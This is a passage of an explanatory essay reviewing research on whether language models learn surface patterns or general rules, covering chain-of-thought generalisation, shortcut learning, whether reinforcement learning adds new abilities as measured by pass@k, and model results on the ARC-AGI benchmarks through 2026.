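The comparison is not entirely fair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, because it cancels out when the gravitational force on the planet is divided by its mass to get its acceleration. The simulation also left out the pull of the planets on one another. The positions therefore contain very little information about a planet's mass, and a model that sees only positions can't work out the force on the planet even if it has learned the law. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because three of the five formulas leave out distance,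 which the model could have worked out from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained models on records of games, and the moves these models considered most likely were usually legal. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The model had kept enough information to predict the next move and lost some of the rest, as we should expect from training that rewards only predicting moves. Similarly, the orbit model was rewarded for predicting positions, which it could do without representing a force.

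The design of a network can make up for this. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Lemos and colleagues, in which a network recovered the law of gravity from orbits after the researchers built Newton's laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the orbit model failed, and it also considers the role of a network's built-in tendencies, or inductive biases.

The orbit model only partly supports the claim that models learn surface patterns, because it did very well on solar systems that were not in its training data. It had learned something general about orbits, but this did not help with questions about forces.

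### Familiar steps in an unfamiliar problem

The orbit model never had to write down a force before predicting a position. Models can do much better when their training data include the intermediate steps. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) offers a theory of when such steps should let a model solve problems unlike any in its training data. The paper treats a chain of thought as one skill that the model uses repeatedly. The model reads the current state of the problem, works out the next step and adds it to the text. Every step can be familiar even if the whole problem is new. For example, a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German by way of French, even if it has never seen a sentence in both English and German.

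Their main theorem says that

loss on the whole problem ≤ C × (loss on step 1 + loss on step 2 + … + loss on step T)

The number C depends on how much text the model writes at each step but not on the number of steps, T. A model that is good enough at every step is therefore also good at the whole problem. But the sum can grow with each extra step, and Liang and colleagues show that this growth is sometimes unavoidable, because one mistake can carry through to the answer.

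Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent of one another, and any mistake spoils the answer. Its chances of solving problems with 10 and 100 steps are

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4% and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 36.6%

Raising the accuracy to 99.9% per step would increase the 100-step figure to about 90.5%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that mistakes are independent. If all the mistakes fell on the same 1% of problems, a model with 99% accuracy per step would solve 99% of problems of any length. If we don't know how the mistakes are related, we know only that the chance of at least one is no more than the sum of the chances at each step. With a 1% chance of a mistake per step, that limit is 10% for ten steps but 100% for a hundred, so it guarantees nothing for the longer problem. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes could do better than any of these figures.

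Liang and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on sequences of symbols with five operations, such as reversing a sequence or removing repeats, and then gave it longer problems:

| Fine-tuning data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step problems, with written steps | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
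| Three-step problems, with written steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three-step problems, answers only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

They also ran a version of SCAN's "jump" test, in which one operation appeared in training only by itself and never in a longer problem. With written steps, the models still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems, depending on the operation.

Accuracy in the table falls faster than it would if mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step. In that case, 99.3% on three steps would mean about 99.8% per step and 98% on nine steps, but the model scored only 79%. Its accuracy per step must therefore fall on longer problems, probably because the steps also become unfamiliar. A nine-step problem starts with a longer list of operations than any the model saw in training. The theory covers this case by adding a term for each step that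 measures how far it has moved from the training distribution.

The written steps also have to contain the right information. The model normally restated the remaining operations and the current sequence at each step. When Liang and colleagues removed these restatements, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%.

The larger models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on two-step problems almost never solved three-step ones, so it is surprising that Qwen3-4B could solve nine-step problems after training on three-step ones. The variety of the training data probably explains much of the difference. Two operations allow four two-step sequences, whereas five operations allow 125 three-step sequences, which are harder to memorise as templates. But Qwen3-4B had also been trained on a huge amount of text before this experiment, and some of it must have involved reversing lists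 and removing repeats, so the new problems were less new to it than they would have been to a model trained from scratch.

### Shortcuts

A model that writes out every step may still take its answer from the wrong place. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, explain this by imagining a learner that always chooses the simplest rule that fits its training data. Suppose it must recognise strings of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and trains on every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. "Accept 01 and 0011" can be simpler than a rule that compares the number of 0s and 1s, so the learner may choose it and then wrongly reject 000111. A preference for simplicity often helps a network generalise, but here it leads to a shortcut, a rule that fits the training data without being the intended one.

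A long chain of thought leaves room for many shortcuts because the model can see everything it has written. Recursive language models keep most of this text out of view. They solve each subtask in a new context that contains only that subtask, and return only the answer. For example, suppose a model must calculate add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. It opens one context for square(double(2)), and from there another for double(2). The innermost context returns 4. The next one squares this to get 16 and returns 6, and the outermost adds 1 to get 7.

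Yang and colleagues trained the same small network in both ways on the same calculations. Both versions were almost always right when the written working was no longer than in training. When the working was 1.5 to 2 times as long as the longest in training, the ordinary version scored 14% (guessing a digit at random would score 10%) and the recursive version scored 99.6%. It still scored 76% when the working was more than five times as long.

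To test whether shortcuts were responsible, the researchers planted some in the training data. In one set of calculations, a value from deep inside the working always equalled the final answer during training but not during the test. On the test, the ordinary version gave this value 93% of the time and the right answer 7% of the time. The recursive version, which no longer had access to the value when it gave its final answer, was right 87% of the time. Across six sets with different shortcuts, the ordinary version scored at most 15% and the recursive version at least 86%.

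The ordinary model failed because its training data also fit an easier rule, not because it lacked the ability. Yang and colleagues prove that an ordinary model can imitate a recursive one if its network is larger by a constant factor. They also prove that when a shortcut is simpler than every rule that uses only the subtask, the model must get some subtask wrong in isolation that it got right inside a longer problem. The models that could carry out two letter operations but not one by itself made this kind of mistake.

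Isolating subtasks does not guarantee success on subtasks unlike those in training. The recursive version lost accuracy on the longest calculations, where some subtasks were also longer than before. Isolation also requires deciding where each subtask begins and ends. The training data marked these boundaries in the experiment, but in an open-ended problem, finding them may be most of the difficulty.

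### How overlapping fragments produce reasoning

The recursive version worked well because each step depended on only a small amount of text. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) uses a similar idea to explain how training on next-token prediction can lead to reasoning. If the correct next token always depends on just the last few tokens, the same short fragments will turn up in many different solutions, and a model that learns what can follow each fragment can join them into solutions it has never seen.

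Learning the transitions between stages instead of complete solutions greatly reduces how much a model has to learn. Imagine solutions with 20 stages and two possible states at each stage, where either state can follow either. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 complete solutions but only 4 × 19 = 76 transitions between neighbouring stages, and four well-chosen solutions contain all of them. Randomly chosen solutions are less efficient, but by a theorem of Nadgir and colleagues, the average number required to supply every transition needed to build 95% of the complete solutions is at most 76 / 0.05 = 1,520. In their experiments with much larger sets, some networks trained on one in a hundred billion of the possible solutions could reproduce over 95% of them.

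The overlap has to be visible in the text, however. In another experiment, the researchers disguised it by swapping symbols for one another. The swaps differed between parts of a solution but were the same in every solution, so the underlying structure was unchanged and a network could in principle have discovered it. Instead, the networks needed about as many examples as if they had to learn each disguised transition separately. They learned the surface transitions and missed the hidden structure, much as the orbit model learned to predict positions without learning the law of force.

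Writing out the state of a problem after each step can make its structure visible to a model. Nadgir and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. When it learned to restate the equation after every operation, it got 97% of the answers right. When it listed the operations without restating the equation, it got 59%, hardly better than the 56% it scored with no working. The version that restated the equation stayed fairly accurate on problems of up to 12 operations, the longest in training, but its accuracy fell on longer ones.

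Longer written reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain. In a test with stories about who knows where an object is, a model that restated the whole situation after each event answered 87% of the questions correctly. A model that described only what had changed wrote about three-quarters as much but answered 44% correctly.

The equation models that never restated their progress reached about 17% of their correct answers by incorrect steps. When the researchers inserted random operations into the working, these models reached the right answer more often than the ones that restated the equation every time, because their answers depended less on what they had written. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning are two ends of a spectrum, and that the structure of the training data determines where a model falls on it.

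The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks today's reasoning models rely on surface patterns more than on learned rules. He told Quanta Magazine that they perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, and that the steps they write out work like mumbling to jog one's memory. His laboratory found that replacing a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones didn't lower its performance on one formal reasoning task.

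Another experiment by Nadgir and colleagues counts against this as a general account. They let Qwen3-14B see only the question and the most recent part of its own working. On a set of mathematics problems where correct solutions ran to over 4,000 tokens, the model kept three-quarters of its usual accuracy when that part was 400 tokens long. It kept only 2% when it saw 400 randomly chosen tokens of its earlier working instead. So on these problems the model relied on particular parts of what it had written, and most of what it needed was in the last 400 tokens.

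### When the pattern claim holds

Neural networks do not always learn surface patterns instead of rules, since some of these models applied a rule well beyond the cases they were trained on. They do learn surface patterns when a rule easier than the intended one fits the training data and nothing steers the model away from it. Three templates were enough to solve the letter problems, and copying a value from the working was enough where shortcuts had been planted. Varying the training data makes templates less useful, and isolating subtasks hides misleading cues. But neither helps much if the steps are unfamiliar, or if the model is asked about something it did not need to represent during training.

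Training on one kind of problem can improve a model's scores on problems that look very different. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, fine-tuned models with eight billion parameters on abstract puzzles, such as finding which variables must be true to satisfy a logical formula. They then tested the models on problems in ordinary language, including detective stories. Scores rose by up to 14.6 points, and training on deduction generally helped most. The models had already learned a great deal from ordinary text, so the puzzles may have taught them to use existing skills better instead of giving them new ones. The quality of the examples also mattered. When one of the models learned from a weaker teacher's solutions, its scores on abstract puzzles fell in 43 of 48 comparisons.

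All the researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that failures in smaller models may not carry over to the newest ones. A large commercial model's training data are far more varied than four kinds of letter problem, which should make it harder for the model to succeed by using templates. But ordinary text often skips steps and is full of cues that usually predict the right answer. The riddle about the goat and the boat may have exposed a shortcut based on such a cue.

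## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reasoning models score far higher than the base models they started from, usually because of reinforcement learning. This training might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make the model more consistent on problems it already solved occasionally. In the second case, reasoning models would be closer to their original training data than their scores suggest. That would support the pattern claim but not prove it, because base models can also answer questions that aren't in their data.

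### Counting attempts

To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers give both models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

because (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k attempts fail. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers collect n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

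pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

A model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at k = 256. Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one, and reinforcement learning changes a model's chances like this:

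| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy problem, one attempt | 20% | 80% |
| Hard problem, one attempt | 2% | 0.05% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 40% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 56% |

The trained model is the better choice for a single answer, but the base model does better with nine or more attempts because it still occasionally solves the hard problem, which the trained model almost never does.

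### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested models for writing code and for solving problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models usually caught up and overtook them. On one mathematics test, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

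In one experiment, they followed Qwen2.5-7B through training and tested it on 821 problems they had kept out of the training data:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score when it had one attempt at each problem, but with 256 attempts at each, the trained model solved about 43 fewer problems than the base model.

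The trained models also solved very few problems that their starting models did not. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, one trained model solved 19, all among the 23 its base model solved. In a set of coding problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those and four others. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions, a method called distillation, did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

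The paper's claim that base models overtake their RL-trained versions "across all benchmarks" is too strong. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms. At 256 attempts per problem, three of the resulting models scored slightly higher than the base model on the 821-problem test, and all six did on an easier test. But none led by more than 1.2 points, so these exceptions don't suggest a large new ability.

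### Ability or lucky guessing?

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would score 0.1% at pass@1, 23% at pass@256 and 64% at pass@1,024. A high score at very large k could therefore be due to luck.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they had solved. On a test of school arithmetic, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The crossings also appeared in the coding tests, where a guessed program would almost never pass all the checks. Luck is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

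Deciding what counts as luck isn't always easy, though. One of the base-model answers that the paper prints as correct is to a question about how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. After two failed attempts, the model finds the right formula but gets two sums wrong, writing 1924 instead of 2024 and 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, and it arrives at the right answer, 73.

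Pass@k is also uninformative when k is larger than the number of attempts someone could realistically run. Unless the software excludes the least likely tokens, a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so any model would eventually write any proof if given unlimited attempts. Pass@k is a better measure of usefulness when something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the right attempt. Without that, a user who receives 255 wrong answers and one right answer gains little.

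### No success, no reward

The way these algorithms work helps explain why they so often improve existing skills instead of adding new ones. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm gives each answer the score

A = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Reinforcement learning then makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has at least one success in 56% of groups of 16 attempts. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 600 contains a success.

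A model might therefore learn a hard skill in stages, if it first trains on problems it can sometimes solve. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with a task that could not have been in Llama 3.1 8B's training data. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them uninformative names such as func_16. One function adds the reversed string to the end, which turns "planet" into "planettenalp". Another removes repeated neighbouring letters, which turns "planettenalp" into "planetenalp".

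They first taught the model all 25 functions one at a time by fine-tuning. They then trained it further in different ways and tested it on combinations of functions that they had left out of this second stage:

| Second stage of training | Two functions in a row | Three functions in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct two-function solutions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
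| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The model in the last row had never trained on problems that combine three functions. It also improved from 1% to about 15% on problems with four. Another version trained on a mix of single functions and pairs. On problems with five functions, its lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts, instead of reversing. On the easiest problems its lead shrank, as in the earlier results. Yuan and colleagues argue that the earlier tests hid new skills by mixing easy and hard problems, and that training a base model on problems it can already solve does little to teach it anything new.

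The skill also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning on the strings alone raised the model's score on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, but only if the model had already learned the basics of Countdown.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends on what Llama could do beforehand. It had learned from ordinary text and code, which contain many functions inside other functions. The first stage, fine-tuning, then trained it on single functions, and afterwards it often ignored all but one function in a problem. Reinforcement learning may have partly restored an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed.

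Other attempts to teach models to combine skills through reinforcement learning were less successful. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on operations on grids of numbers. When the models had trained only on single operations, reinforcement learning produced no successful combinations. After the models had seen worked examples of two operations, reinforcement learning raised scores by 2.1 points at 64 attempts but not at 256 or more, and it didn't help with programs of three or four operations.

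The worked examples helped only when no single operation could replace the pair. For instance, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it 180 degrees, so a model can get that example right without combining two operations.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar need for examples. In its experiments, reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if fine-tuning had included some two-part problems.

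Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these results. Even a model that has reliably mastered every part of a problem won't learn to combine them if it never produces a complete solution during training, because it never earns a reward. In Qu's experiments on three small language models, a modest number of worked examples of combining the parts was enough to start the learning. This fits the other findings, since the Llama model could already solve some two-function problems, while the grid models apparently could not solve any combinations until they had seen examples.

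### Problems just out of reach

To rule out the possibility that a model already had an ability before reinforcement learning, researchers have to control what it learns from the start. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained networks with 100 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, then applied reinforcement learning with problems of various lengths. An attempt counted as correct only if every step was correct, so lucky guesses earned no credit.

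On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. Training worked best on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve given many attempts. Training on these also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or much too hard.

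In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a skill would carry over when the same arithmetic was about something else, such as teachers in a school instead of animals in a zoo. During pre-training, the models saw problems of every length in one setting, but only two-operation problems in the other, rarer setting. The researchers then used both settings equally in reinforcement learning. The models transferred their skill to the rarer setting, even on problems with 20 operations, if it had made up 1% of the pre-training data, but not if it had made up 0.1% or less.

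On short problems in the new setting, the models' correct solutions were structured much like those from the familiar setting. On longer problems, the models produced more structures that differed from the familiar ones, so they weren't simply reusing old solutions. This is good evidence against the pattern claim for these models, though it comes only from very small networks doing arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning in which the model learns to predict text closer to the later tasks. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Part of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning can therefore depend on how well the earlier stages prepared the model.

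### Longer training and larger models

Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would eventually let a model surpass its base model. The best-known attempt is ProRL, a 2025 method that trains for much longer than usual. *CoScale-RL* (2026) summarises ProRL's claim as that prolonged training can itself extend what a model can do, and Zhang and colleagues cite ProRL's success on synthetic tasks that base models did badly on.

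A broad comparison of released models is less encouraging. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 of them, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. Yang divided each improvement into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the problems that the starting model solved but the released model got wrong in all eight attempts, the third part was at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

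Even those few points mostly disappeared when examined more closely. Yang examined 121 physics results in which only the trained model had succeeded. In 87 of these, the starting model solved the problem when given 56 more attempts. Another 22 results did not recur when Yang ran the models again, and 9 differed only in the form of the answer, which left 3. For the second version of ProRL, the whole gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing within that limit. Across the 20 models, longer training had almost no correlation with solving new problems.

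The starting models were already reasoning models trained by distillation, so they may have had less left to learn than an ordinary base model. The definition of a new problem also excludes any problem on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once. Including those it never solved raises ProRL's figure to 6.7 points. So Yang's results are strong evidence that most of the improvement in these models comes from greater reliability and finishing within the token limit, but they don't rule out some new ability from prolonged training.

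The choice of training problems may matter more than how long training lasts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning can't effectively take a model beyond what its base model can do, because the model earns no reward on the problems that most need new ways of reasoning. It proposes training with a curriculum, a planned order of problems, instead. The experiments with problems just out of reach support this idea, since their gains depended on how hard the training problems were.

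The idea behind the string experiment also works on ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes joining two problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. Four models with 4 to 30 billion parameters scored 69% to 80% on chains of three problems after training on such pairs, compared with 40% to 70% after reinforcement learning on single problems. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so the improvement could reflect either a new ability or greater reliability.

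Outsiders can't easily repeat such comparisons on the best commercial models, because companies rarely release the base models.

### Tasks with many steps

An AI agent that uses tools can react to what it finds, so its training data include results that weren't in the original text. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with seven billion parameters to answer questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained agent solved five that the base model couldn't and failed one that the base model could solve. On mathematics without tools, it solved three problems that the base model couldn't and failed three that the base model could solve.

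Zhai and colleagues say that the expansion is specific to questions with dependent searches. But their agent also gained five questions and lost one among those that needed two independent searches, so these numbers don't support that distinction. The numbers are also small enough that the difference could be due to chance, since six fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time.

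In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found clearer gains, with trained agents staying ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. However, the trained agents' individual decisions were no better on average. When both versions of a four-billion-parameter model faced the same situation, the trained one chose the better action 47% of the time in a coding task and 43% in a simple grid game. After a deliberately inserted mistake, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. The training had mainly made the agent better at recovering from errors and keeping a long task going.

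Zhu and colleagues also found that the trained agent's separate actions were fairly probable for the base model, while its complete sequences were far less probable. For example, if a base model would take each of 40 steps with a probability of 80%, it will produce the whole sequence about once in 7,500 attempts. If training raises the probability of each step to 95%, the model will produce the sequence in about 13% of attempts. Training can therefore enable a model to complete a task that its base model would almost never complete, even if no single step was improbable before. This is only a change in probabilities, but such a change is also how a model would acquire a new skill.

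### What kind of skill is new

In the experiments that found new skills, the models already knew the component skills and sometimes produced a complete solution, and the training rewarded them for combining those skills on problems they couldn't yet solve reliably. The 2025 paper *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* gives further evidence that knowing the component skills matters. It reports that trained models increased their lead over starting models that had learned these skills, at up to 512 attempts. When the starting model had instead memorised the combined task, it matched the trained model within 32 attempts.

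All these new skills were combinations of old ones. Two sets of experiments also tested for new strategies, using categories much like Boden's exploration, combination and transformation. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate mathematical skills seldom combined them, and scored close to zero in most cases that needed a different kind of strategy. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models that wrote programs to simulate moving objects did much better at combination, rising from almost zero to 60–70% on some unseen pairs of skills. But they still scored near zero when the objects had to move in a qualitatively new way, such as along a path that repeats perfectly. A model that never tries the right strategy during training gets no reward for it, so reinforcement learning alone would have had nothing to reinforce.

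## Performance on tasks the model has not met before

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of leading commercial models, so they can rarely check whether a model has already seen a problem. Instead, they can write new problems and keep them secret, or change a famous problem so that the original answer is wrong. If models succeed only when the answer follows a common pattern, they should fail both kinds of test.

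### Puzzles that teach their own rule

François Chollet's ARC tests use secret problems. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle from the first version, some of the green lines on a black background form closed loops. In the second grid of each pair, the squares inside the loops are yellow, while shapes with a gap in the outline stay black inside.

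Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, told Scientific American in *AI's Achilles Heel* that each ARC-AGI question demonstrates a small skill that the test-taker must then use. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so knowing the answer to one doesn't give the answer to the next. To limit contamination, the foundation reports top scores only on puzzles it doesn't publish. Chollet and colleagues report that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, out of no more than ten who tried it.

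OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. By December, according to ARC Prize, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Claude Opus 5 at 90.4% in July 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. People designed each game by hand. In one, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, controls lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that players get no instructions, rules or stated goals. They have to discover what each action does and what counts as winning, and later levels combine what they have learned into harder puzzles.

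The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as how many levels it completes. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula. For a game with L levels, of which the player completes the first k, it is

(1 × e₁ + 2 × e₂ + … + k × eₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + L)

Here e is (h/a)² for each level, where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the player took. The value of e can't exceed 1.15, and a player can't score more than it would by matching the baseline on every level it completed. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first level of a three-level game, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the second, and never finishes the third. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 6, or 25%.

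A player that completed every level but always took ten times as many actions as the baseline would score 1%. A very low score can therefore result from slow learning or from no learning. The baseline is fairly demanding because it is the median among people who completed the level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that humans can solve all the games, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this means at least two people beat each one. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

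Models improved very quickly:

| Model and month in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading models, March | under 1% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The November scores on the standard setup appear in two reviews by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize lists Fable's 97.7% without naming the setup, but the score is so far above 79% that it presumably comes from an adapted setup.

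With the adapted setup and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average it took about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could win the games. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game.

The model kept notes on positions, rules and plans as it played, using a compact code of its own, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for two of the coloured mechanisms. In a separate test that let it run programs, it began the maze game by writing a program to find its way around. It then wrote others to fight guards and predict patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened.

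This is strong evidence against the pattern claim. The model could not have retrieved the hidden games' rules from the public games, so it had to discover them by acting. Even if it was following a more general familiar pattern, such as trying each control and noting what changes, a method that general works in games nobody has played before, and people use it too.

### What the setups change

The gap between the two columns comes mostly from differences in what the model could remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the software deleted the oldest of these once the record passed 175,000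 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. This raised the model's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize's standard setup now lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. Neither setup gives the model any information about a game's rules.

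According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defends the standard setup by arguing that using the same software for every company makes the comparison fair. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points above its best score of 62.7% in the standard setup. TNW is right that Astra's 99.9% shouldn't be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different setups. The fairer comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%.

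However, TNW's headline goes too far. Someone who forgot their own reasoning after every move would also play badly, but we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't understand the game. When testing whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules, it seems reasonable to let it remember what it has already worked out.

The way a game looks can also hide an ability. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close to the original as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, completed every level in a median of 24 steps, compared with 23 for people. Some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, so the text versions may have been easier, but the result suggests that early models struggled with the grids partly because they had trouble perceiving them.

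### Practice on similar puzzles

Keeping a game secret doesn't prevent a company from training its models on similar ones. The company could use the 25 public games, or generate thousands of imitations and train on them with reinforcement learning. A hidden game might then be a new combination of familiar parts. The Decoder named targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible reasons for Claude Opus 5's jump in July. Chollet had guessed that a leading model would master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how much companies explicitly targeted it, but it took less than six months.

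Chollet and colleagues found evidence of such exposure with the earlier puzzles. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as a grid of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, but in its reasoning the model matched the numbers to the colours that ARC uses. It had evidently learned a good deal about ARC puzzles in training, although it may not have seen that particular one.

A system can also do well on a test without having much general ability. The ARC Prize competition invites teams to build systems specially for these puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24% the year before. If a specialised system can do that, a similar score doesn't by itself show that a chatbot can handle novelty in general.

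Public games are even weaker evidence, because someone else may have already worked out how to play them. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026), an agent using the fairly small Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96% on these games after learning from manuals written by a stronger model's agent. ARC Prize keeps its hidden games secret for this reason. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize initially declined to test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's policy would have required letting the company retain the questions.

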